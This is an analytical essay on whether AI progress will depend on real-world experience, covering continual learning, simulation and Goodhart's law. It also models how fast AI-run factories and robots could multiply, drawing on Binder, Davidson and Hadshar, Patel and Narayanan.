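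Automated researchers could make those training runs take much less work. If an AI system could set one up in minutes, the biologist would only have to label a batch of slides. That is still practice on real material, but it might take her only an afternoon.

### Simulation and Goodhart's law

Automated researchers might try to avoid the outside world by simulating it. Reed thinks they would run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school under pressure to raise exam results can teach better or drill its pupils on likely questions, and the results alone won't show which it did.

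Reed imagines a future version of Claude trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States. If it has only a test of presidential campaigning, it can keep raising the successor's score without knowing whether the successor would impress real voters. Software has a milder form of this problem, since a project's maintainers often reject code that passed the automatic tests. The "Goodhart singularity" in Reed's title is an AI that appears from its test scores to be approaching superintelligence but whose improvement doesn't carry over outside the laboratory.

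This is a good reason to distrust a simulator that nobody has checked against reality. But checking may not take much contact with the world. Researchers could compare a simulated accounts department with a few hundred real invoices and correct its mistakes. A simulated presidential campaign is much harder to check, because there is only one election every four years.

Simulators already work well for some physical problems. Engineers test circuits and aircraft wings on computers before anyone builds them, and roboticists have trained legged robots to walk in simulation and used the trained program on real machines. Known equations cover most of what matters in these cases, and engineers can measure the rest, such as weight and friction. They can also vary those values during training so the robot can still walk when the real floor is slightly more slippery than the simulated one. Reed's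 claim is therefore too broad. It applies best to processes that people don't yet understand or haven't measured.

His other reason, which he calls more speculative, is that in markets, knowledge of what people want is scattered among millions of them, and much of it comes out only when they make a choice. He associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. For example, no database records whether enough people on a street will pay £14 a bowl at a new noodle bar, and the residents may not know themselves until they have seen the menu. A simulator would have to be built on guesses about their reactions, so an AI system that practised on it would be learning from those guesses.

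But the noodle bar's competitors don't have this information either. Good restaurateurs also open without knowing what local customers will pay, and they do well because they choose sensible things to try, notice problems early and change the menu. An AI system could be better than any human at this and still need several weeks of real customers for each new restaurant. The Hayekian point limits what anyone can know before opening, but it doesn't limit how good a newcomer's judgement can be. Nobody knows whether an AI system could develop that judgement by practising on invented customers.

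Reed compares the problem to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes him around 12 hours to play. He enjoys planning his strategy for weeks beforehand, but the plan is usually useless after about five minutes. An AI system could play millions of games against copies of itself. It would get good at beating the copies, but Reed's friends might still play in ways it did not predict.

### Learning after release

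An AI system might instead be deployed without any of these skills but learn each one quickly on the job. Researchers call this continual learning, in which a model keeps improving through use after its main training has ended. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop it in isolation. He argues that they would need a diverse set of real problems, as evolution had, to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

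The comparison with evolution supports his opponents' view at least as much as his own. Our ancestors evolved without contract law or chipmaking, yet people can learn both, so the varied problems our ancestors faced were enough to produce that ability. A data centre can supply varied problems too, such as the training environments Greenblatt has in mind, though nobody knows whether that is the right sort of variety.

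*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, shows that researchers can make some progress on this inside a container. Its method quickly changes the text supplied to a model to take in the details of a task, and slowly changes the model's internal numbers so that it keeps its general abilities. On reasoning tasks, this was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The models also forgot less and adapted better to the next task. The paper doesn't show whether these gains would carry over to an office or a factory.

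Today's models mostly carry lessons from one session to the next as written notes. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never played either. He argues that no beginner could play well just by reading the instructions, however good they became. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions improved as he rewrote its paragraphs, but it lost its sense of his style when the session ended.

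Written notes may work better for office jobs than for learning the saxophone, since much office knowledge is already in writing. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that memory and information supplied during a task can replace updating a model's weights for most practical purposes. Its author is fairly confident of this but describes the proposed training method as an untested sketch. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi argues that AI could transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would reorganise their work around what the models can do.

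### Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion

Patel thinks there could be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" if AI systems learn on the job as people do. Copies of one model would take different jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned. In effect, a single AI would be learning every job in the world, and it might become superintelligent without further progress in algorithms. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human.

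Patel agrees with Reed that skill comes mainly from experience, but he expects much more dramatic results once AI systems can learn from it. By December 2025 he was more cautious about how fast this would happen, writing that continual learning would probably arrive in stages, with human-level performance another 5 to 10 years away. He also expected diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand would learn less.

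How quickly the returns diminish depends on how many rare problems matter. Suppose an important problem comes up once in 10,000 projects. A model used on a thousand projects would have about a 10% chance of encountering it at all, while a model used on a million would encounter it about 100 times. In a field with many rare but important problems, the model would keep learning from wider use for much longer.

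Patel has also changed his emphasis on competition. In December he thought rivals would soon copy any company that made progress on continual learning, so no company would get far ahead. By August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expected the advantage of being ahead to grow. The best model would attract more difficult work and more feedback, which would help it improve faster. Customers would also be reluctant to switch, because they would lose an AI that had spent months learning about their organisation.

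Companies would then have a strong reason to release their best models early. Patel notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. Under continual learning, that delay would have meant four months of lost experience. He thinks companies might subsidize customers who let the AI train on their work and withhold the best models from those who refuse.

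### Narayanan and Kapoor's slower loop

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who call their framework "AI as Normal Technology", also expect use and improvement to reinforce each other, but much more slowly. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing". People adopt a product, developers learn from its failures what to improve, and the better product attracts more users. The speed of this loop depends on how fast people and organisations adopt the product.

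How much an AI system can learn by practice also depends on how much harm its mistakes do. In Asterisk, Narayanan treated this as a separate problem from scarce data. A system that writes a poor research report does less damage than one that acts in the world and, for example, buys the wrong things. Developers can let a system that writes reports make thousands of mistakes while it learns, but they can't do that with a self-driving car on a public road.

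Narayanan therefore expects AI that can do a wide range of economically valuable work to come from decades of gradual adoption, not directly from a laboratory. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he reports that the accuracy of leading companies' AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. His team measured reliability by whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, recognises its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. The gap is evidence that reliability improves slowly under current methods. If Lambert is right about focused effort, though, it could rise much faster once companies make it a target.

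Narayanan and Patel disagree about why companies have been slow to use AI. Narayanan compares AI to electricity in factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and it took 40 years to develop a factory layout that made good use of electric power. Patel says slow adoption is an excuse for models that still aren't good enough. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a truly capable AI would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes.

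Each comparison fits a different kind of AI. A system that learns the way a good employee does could fit into an existing company, but a company would have to reorganise around a system that can't. The electricity comparison suits today's models better but may not suit their successors.

Lambert, by contrast, was confident in Interconnects that the industry would achieve continual learning, which means training models while they are in use. He thinks it will be much harder to get one model to act well in many real-world settings, because each setting allows different actions and conditions keep changing. Much of the training would therefore go into maintaining existing performance. A reader who expects a rapid intelligence explosion replied that superhuman AI researchers could solve this even if it would have taken people a long time.

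Lambert returned to the subject in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), arguing that automated research does well at improving a single score, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills. He expects AI progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. His view of where the difficulty lies is an expert's judgement, and he gives no measurement of how well future systems would cope with it.

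### A delay of uncertain length

Reed makes a good case that AI systems will need some contact with the world, both to learn many skills and to confirm that they have learned them. He doesn't show that this contact has to be long or widespread. Better sample efficiency would shorten it as soon as a system started work, and simulation could replace much of it where the physics is well understood. Reed also doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and his argument wouldn't support that conclusion.

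Reed's view still leads to different predictions from Greenblatt's. If Reed is right, AI ability outside coding should improve one field at a time, after companies start using AI in that field or gain access to its data. AI should also improve more in a field that shares its data than in an equally difficult field that doesn't. Greenblatt expects broad training to produce large gains even in fields where AI has had little practice.

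The others who stress experience or focused effort make somewhat different predictions:

| View | What ability in a field should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reed | AI use in that field, or access to its data | An isolated laboratory produces a strong real-world skill |
| Patel | Experience pooled from many copies, once they can learn on the job | AI systems that learn like people but gain little from wider use |
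| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual adoption by organisations | Rapid success in the real world after training mostly in a laboratory |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Researchers' attention and spending | Frequent large gains in fields that nobody targeted |

Narayanan has named some results that would change his mind. In Asterisk, he said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. A general assistant that reliably sent emails and booked flights by 2025 or 2026 would also have shifted his view a lot.

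Companies tend to use AI where it already works well, so showing that AI is best in the fields where they use it most would not be enough to support Reed's view. A better test would look at changes in data access that are unrelated to a model's ability. Suppose a government shared its battlefield records with one drone developer but not with another that used an equally good model. If Reed is right, the developer with the records would pull ahead in drone design, even if the two models remained equally good at everything else.

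## How factories and robots could multiply themselves

AI systems might learn to run factories and robots, either in a data centre or on the job. If they do, the physical economy could grow far faster than it does now, because machines would build robot workers as well as tools.

Today, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this to explain why the world's stock of machines doesn't grow explosively. Machines have always needed human workers, and factories can't produce those. If AI-controlled robots could do almost all skilled manual work, they could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots, and build factories and power stations. The new robots could then work on the next round of building.

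Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), their Forethought research note, which they describe as rough, divides it into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar guess could raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots replace those workers in autonomous factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a very wide range of structures.

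Davidson and Hadshar describe a set of factories that could together reproduce everything in the set, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Each factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the early robots might look like people, because today's equipment suits human bodies, but more specialised machines would probably replace them.

They expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and go more slowly. Data on physical work is expensive to collect, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model at once, but would need years to make millions of robots.

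### How long the first doubling might take

Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of the second stage by the time it takes to double the number of robots and similar machines. They assume today's physical technology, plus cheap AI that controls robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies. They estimate a doubling time of about a year, using two methods.

One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare the value of what a factory makes in a year with what the factory is worth. A billion-dollar factory that makes a billion dollars' worth of equipment a year could reproduce itself in a year. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to a little under half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. They also expect the gain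 from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour costs that the comparison leaves out.

This method is quick but crude. It counts everything manufacturers make, including food and medicines, as if it were factory equipment, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

The other way is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, at twice a person's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months.

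But the price of one robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since the factory goes on making robots for years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, new factories would be needed constantly, and building them quickly costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would remove the cost of the human mental work in making robots.

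An automated economy can take much longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks, but that an automated economy would take around a year to double. Most of what the economy has to copy is buildings, machinery and power supply, which would still be expensive even if robots were cheap.

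The one-year figure is also uncertain, because the research note suggests about a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of one of its appendices. For comparison, the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, and the latest doubling in the number of robots took six years.

### Binder's calculation from American industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) follows the whole supply chain, which avoids the gaps in the simple factory comparison. He concludes that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. The first part of his online series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives the details.

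The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes it, the problem is to decide which production processes to run and which to leave idle if the economy is to grow as fast as possible. Binder's version has five steps:

1. He takes government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars.
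2. He adds the buildings and equipment that each industry needs for a dollar of yearly output, and how fast they wear out.
3. He replaces the workers. Industries buy robots at $30,000 each for physical work, and computing services for all work. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people.
4. He sets household consumption and foreign trade to zero, so that all output goes back into production.
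5. He finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, with every industry growing at the same rate.

For each product, the accounts have to balance:

output = goods used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + (growth rate × capital stock)

We can solve this by hand for an imaginary economy with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of goods, wears out 8 cents of capital and requires a capital stock of 70 cents. That leaves 42 cents for expansion, so the growth rate is 0.42 / 0.70, or 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.6, or about 14 months. Binder solves the same problem by computer for all the industries at once.

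His answer depends partly on how many hours the factories run. If they run as much as they do today, the growth rate is 0.56 a year and output doubles in 1.2 years. If they run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in about ten and a half months. The table starts from the emergency case and changes one assumption at a time.

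| Change to the emergency case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Factories never stop at all | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times the capital | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Factories run only as much as today | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Oil and gas fields need five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Materials for buildings wait two years before use | 0.49 | 1.4 |
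| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Owners reinvest only half of output | About 0.4 | 1.7 |

Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. By his figures, the growth rate would fall by about two-fifths, a sizable drop, although the economy would still double in 18 months.

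Of the changes in the table, lower reinvestment slows growth the most, and how much to reinvest is more a matter of choice than of engineering. When Binder combines costlier mining and energy with moderate construction delays, the economy doubles in 1.2 years. Adding a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save raises the doubling time to 2.2 years. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy put only a fifth of its net output into growth, the same calculation would give a doubling time of about six years.

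Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. This is a good reason to expect high investment during an arms race, but a less convincing one for a peaceful democracy whose voters want better houses and hospitals now.

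Binder's most important assumption, which is not in the table, is that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots. He says current systems are not close to this, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His calculation therefore estimates how much would follow if AI could do all the work in factories, but it can't be used to judge whether skill at AI research carries over to them.

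The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that much faster growth is hard to believe when advanced economies already struggle to sustain about 3% a year. Binder replies that today's economies can't manufacture workers, and that he is measuring physical output, not gross domestic product (GDP). If full automation is possible, past growth rates are a poor guide to what would follow. They are better evidence that full automation may be much harder than it sounds.

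### Getting there from today's economy

An economy could double every year only if it already had the right mix of industries. At maximum growth, machinery would rise from about 1% of American output today to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Much of the existing capital is in houses, shops and offices, which are little use for making steel. Binder finds that scrapping or converting some of it would save at most a few months.

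The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast today's economy could grow while people go on consuming at least as much as they do now. It tracks energy production, because everything needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With full reinvestment and no construction delays, the first doubling still takes 2.4 years. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

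Some parts may be much harder to multiply than the averages suggest. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, since chipmaking is extremely complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital, and that an economy could expand chipmaking early to allow for the long lead times. But he had not investigated this in detail and accepted that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry.

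The reader's objection is strong. In the tables, a dollar's worth of excavators or chipmaking equipment can count equally as machinery, and twice the inputs always produce twice the output. But if the only company that makes an essential part needs three years to double production, extra steel won't help. The rest of the economy has to wait, find another supplier or redesign its products to do without the part. As another reader pointed out, many robots might work with older chips, but the data centres that control them may need newer ones.

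Some jobs may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move to the remaining tasks. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling when 95% of a job becomes instantaneous. Growing 20-fold takes a little over four doublings, which would leave time to automate the last tasks. But the argument holds only if the displaced workers can do those tasks, and a former lorry driver can't quickly learn to repair the machines that print circuits onto silicon.

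Permits could add years to any large project. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for new power stations and high-technology factories at one to three years, excluding permits. They and Binder argue that slow approval in one country would only move the growth elsewhere, since any country that allowed it would soon have most of the world's industry. That may be true in the long run, but at first a permissive country would still have to import specialised machines and materials, which the countries that had restricted robots could refuse to sell.

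### When each doubling is faster than the last

Binder holds technology fixed, so the economy in his model eventually grows exponentially, with each doubling taking the same time. In practice, technology improves as an economy grows, through more research and more experience in production. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that in standard growth models, doubling every input therefore more than doubles output. Once labour can expand along with machines, growth speeds up.

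Davidson and Hadshar estimate this acceleration from experience curves, which show how the cost of a product falls as total production rises. If robots and the equipment used to make them become twice as easy to produce, the same economy can add them twice as fast. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about three doublings of production. The figure is 1 to 2.5 doublings for computer hardware and 2 to 10 for energy technologies. Based on these records, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

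Call the first doubling time *T*, and suppose it halves after every *n* doublings. With *T* at one year and *n* at 3, the first four stages look like this:

| Doubling time during the stage | Length of the stage | Time since the start | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 3 years | 8 times the original |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 3 months | 9 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
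| 6.5 weeks | 4.5 months | About 5.6 years | 4,096 times |

Each stage lasts half as long as the one before, so the total approaches a fixed limit however many stages we add:

*nT* + *nT*/2 + *nT*/4 + … = 2*nT*

In this example the limit is six years. In the formula, the economy becomes infinitely large by then, so something in the real world has to stop the pattern earlier. For *n* from 1 to 5, the limit ranges from 2 to 10 years, or from 4 to 20 years if the first doubling took two years. Shifting today's economy towards heavy industry could add more years.

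The estimate of *n* is the weakest part of this analysis. Experience curves come from industries that often had decades to learn, while a lot of outside research was also going on. Engineers may learn less from a thousand factories built in one month than from a thousand built over ten years, because they have no time to see how the first ones wear out. Abundant AI research could instead bring costs down faster than the curves suggest.

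Costs also have to fall for everything the economy needs to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of equipment could hold back the rest if its cost fell slowly as more of it was made and it had no good substitute.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why a falling doubling time doesn't by itself lead to infinite growth at a fixed date. The philosopher Toby Ord is writing about AI that improves AI, but his mathematics applies to any process whose output feeds back into it. He separates the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once. For robots, that would be the time from starting to build a factory to having its products build the next one. The two are related as follows:

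doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor per round)

Suppose every round takes exactly a year, and the stock doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, with the factor doubling each round. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to four, and keeps falling towards zero, so growth is faster than exponential. But only five rounds fit into five years, so the stock is still finite at the end, at 32,768 times its original size.

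Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time available, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. Ord cites an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI took over the work of improving computers, and each doubling in their speed made the AI twice as fast, the doublings might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and all of them would be over within four years. The total is 2*nT*, with *n* at 1 and *T* at two years.

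If each round must take at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite by any fixed date. Once rounds reach that minimum, growth becomes ordinary exponential growth, provided each round still multiplies the stock by the same factor.

Exponential growth can still be extremely fast. If each round in the example with *n* at 3 doubles the stock but takes at least 6.5 weeks, growth speeds up for about five years and then stays at eight doublings a year, which multiplies the stock by 256 every year. So we need to know whether there is a minimum time per round and how short it is.

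Construction time probably limits how quickly factories can multiply, at least at first. Most factories take one or two years to build, and the fastest large projects take about six months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. On average, materials would be on site for about half that time before becoming useful, since builders install some of them near the end.

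Chemistry limits how fast some steps can go. For example, engineers usually judge the strength of concrete after 28 days, and extra workers don't make it harden faster. Builders can partly get around this by heating the concrete, casting parts in advance or using steel frames.

Delays also cost more as growth speeds up, because anything that sits in a half-built factory could have been multiplying elsewhere. Waiting raises the effective cost of materials by this factor:

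2^(waiting time / doubling time)

If the economy doubles every ten and a half months, a three-month wait makes materials about 22% more expensive. If it doubles every month, the same wait makes them eight times as expensive. Binder also finds, in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that delays matter more when growth is faster. Construction time is therefore a weak objection to yearly doublings, but a strong one to weekly doublings unless factories become much quicker to build.

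### Minerals and energy

The Earth has enough raw material for several doublings, although some designs would have to change. Binder finds that iron and aluminium are plentiful for an economy of any size he considers. Copper is the hardest case. An economy ten times the size of today's would rely on ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% now. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and getting them out may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

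MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much bigger expansion, in which solar power supplies 100 times today's energy. With present designs, this would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold less than 7 billion. They suggest mining much poorer sources, but that looks difficult because it would take far more energy. Using aluminium instead seems more promising. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

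Oil would run short sooner, since, according to Binder, building an economy four times as large would use most of the remaining reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. In Binder's solar-powered scenario, the economy doubles in about a year and a half, but it has only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, so with today's technology a solar economy would probably take longer than that to double.

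Sunlight sets a much higher limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the solar energy reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. Fewer than 100,000 such robots existed when they wrote, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. Even if the growth rate doubled only once every five doublings of the robot population, the doubling time would fall from a year to under a week before the robots reached this limit.

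But robots can't multiply a billionfold unless mines, factories and power stations grow with them, and those start from a much larger base. People already produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reaching 5% would take a 500-fold increase, or only about nine doublings. By then, the doubling time would fall to less than a day with *n* at 1, to about six and a half weeks with *n* at 3, and only to three and a half months with *n* at 5.

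If energy use grows at the same rate as industry, industry on Earth can double every week only with rapid learning or a faster start. More efficient machines or solar power stations in space would allow further growth, though the economy would first have to build and launch the stations.

### Nanotechnology and the comparison with living things

In the last stage, machines get smaller. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small things are quicker to build because they have more surface, relative to their mass, through which to take in material. A cube one-tenth as wide as another has ten times as much surface per gram. Bacteria also reproduce faster than larger organisms.

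The third stage in Davidson and MacAskill's podcast conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, is "atomically precise manufacturing". MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as building structures by guiding the motion of reactive molecules, ideally with something like a 3D printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms. Living cells already do some of this when they assemble proteins from genetic instructions, so molecular machines can work. But cells make a limited range of materials, mostly in water, and nobody has built a machine that can make chips or engines in a similar way.

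Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast such machines could reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double. They set aside bacteria, some of which double within hours, because organisms without brains may be too simple to build complex machines.

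This probably isn't a limit. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI systems elsewhere could send the machines instructions, in which case the machines wouldn't need brains and bacteria would be a relevant comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention one bacterium with a reported doubling time of less than ten minutes. They also point out that evolution can't favor a change that is harmful in the short term but allows faster growth later, whereas an engineer can choose to make one.

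The speed at which fruit flies multiply does not show that a robot economy could double in days. A laboratory fruit fly eats food that other organisms have already grown, and it produces only more flies. Robots would have to produce their own energy and refined materials, and an economy that people could use would also need products such as steel, motors and computer chips. A fairer comparison would include growing the flies' food, and most crops take months to ripen.

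## Whether superhuman hardware research would be enough on its own

Calculations of yearly doubling assume that AI can both design products and work in the factories that make them. But AI might become far better than any person at designing chips, robots and machines while remaining no better than people at running a factory, firm or government. How much of the rapid growth would remain in that case?

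Greenblatt thinks the world could still change radically. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared having such AI to arriving in the 18th century with steamships, telegraphs and early machine guns. A visitor with those wouldn't need to be good at persuading Parliament. Greenblatt said this was basically his view.

Patel's visitor already has the steamships, though, and would have a harder time with only the drawings. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but his first commercial engines did not start work until 1776, after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built a machine that could bore a large cylinder accurately.

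Greenblatt's own list also includes building fabs, orchestrating factories and operating robots, as well as chip research and robot design. AI that could do all this would already have most of the physical skills in dispute, and could multiply factories quickly even if it lacked political skill. It is harder to tell whether AI that can only design could do the same.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

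| Loop | What improves | What it needs besides research |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Computing time for experiments |
| Chip technology | The computing power of each chip | Test chips, and fabs able to make the new design |
| Chip production | The number of chips | New fabs, equipment, materials and electricity |

Research alone can drive only the software loop. In the chip technology loop, research supplies the improvements, but a fab must make the new chips before anyone benefits. A fab can make some new circuit designs with its existing machines, but a new kind of transistor often needs different ones. The chip production loop consists mostly of building, so research alone can do little to speed it up.

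Chip research has had remarkable returns. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings and a million-fold rise is about 20, so each doubling of investment went with almost five doublings of computing power. (The article gives a fivefold increase per doubling, which is much less than its own figures imply.)

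But chipmakers kept building new fabs throughout those 40 years. The figures reflect the combined effect of research and construction, so nobody can tell from them how far research would have got with the fabs of 1971.

AI that only designs could also use factories in other industries. During the Second World War, American car factories switched to making military aircraft. 80,000 Hours estimates that today's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched in the same way. AI could design the robot and the new production line, and people could convert the factories. But the robots would be worth making only if something could control them well, which is a separate skill from designing them.

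80,000 Hours expects the intelligence explosion to fizzle out without useful robots. Once everyone had the equivalent of a hundred experts checking every small decision, another AI chip would earn less than it cost to make, and companies would stop buying them.

### Directing human workers

AI that couldn't control robots might still direct people. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and the AI would watch what they did and advise them as they worked. It could use the recordings to improve a whole factory's methods. On a complicated project, it could keep track of hundreds of people and change the plan when one team fell behind.

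Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because it requires progress only in mental skills. They don't give a date for it, but they think it could in principle spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

Their estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output, in their Forethought research note, multiplies three rough guesses:

- Better workers would double output. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and American labourers' pay ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.
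- Better organisation would triple it, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- More manual workers would double it again, as people who used to do mental work moved to physical jobs.

Together these make 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

The guesses overlap somewhat, because top firms do well partly by employing better workers. The extra workers would also need tools. Economists often estimate that 1% more labour, with no extra machinery, raises American output by about 0.6%. By that rule, a fourfold increase in effective labour (twice as many workers, each twice as good) would multiply output by only 2.3. Better organisation would bring the total increase in output to about sevenfold.

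AI that is good only at hardware research would achieve much less than that. The threefold gain from organisation depends on AI managing at least as well as the best firms do now. The additional manual workers become available only if AI takes over office jobs. The remaining gain, a factor of up to two from coaching, also requires AI to know the jobs it coaches people to do.

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objected that the tenfold estimate may be much too low. He said Davidson and Hadshar assumed that worker quality follows a normal distribution, in which nobody is very far from the average. If the distribution has a fat tail, a few people are many times better than the rest, and the gain from AI bringing everyone up to their level would be far larger.

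An invented example shows how much this could matter. If output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25% of the average, the best worker in a thousand produces about 1.8 times the average. If output follows a common fat-tailed distribution (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), that worker produces about 16 times the average.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that studies usually find a bell curve, even when they measure output objectively, though they may miss effects such as a worker's influence on team morale. Manheim thinks the studies often count the wrong thing. The number of dishes prepared or papers written doesn't vary much between people, but profits and citations do. He accepted that the number of items a manual worker makes has a limited range, but argued that quality, consistency and the ability to scale up could vary far more. He had no direct evidence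 of this for manual workers, and said it probably wouldn't show up in the figures firms collect.

A fat tail of exceptional performers would help only if AI could teach others what makes those people exceptional. Coaching may not turn an average welder into the best in a thousand, and some of the largest differences in profit come from luck. Redesigning the factory so that the job no longer needs an exceptional welder might help more. That is closer to hardware research, so AI that can only design things could do part of it.

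The estimate may also be too low for poor countries. Its figures come from comparing workers and firms in similar conditions, mostly in America. A company in India might gain much more by giving inexperienced workers expert instruction, unless bad roads, unreliable electricity or weak courts are what hold it back.

### Whether one country could pull ahead

A country with such AI might gain a lasting lead over the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic route to dominance, leaving war aside. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth instead speeds up as an economy gets larger, a small lead widens. The essay uses this equation, where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant:

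*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

For example, two economies might start with outputs of 60 and 40 and not trade or share technology. If *k* is chosen so that the larger economy's output would become infinite after ten years, then after nine years its output is 600 and the smaller economy's is 100. The larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%, and it reaches about 98% shortly before year ten.

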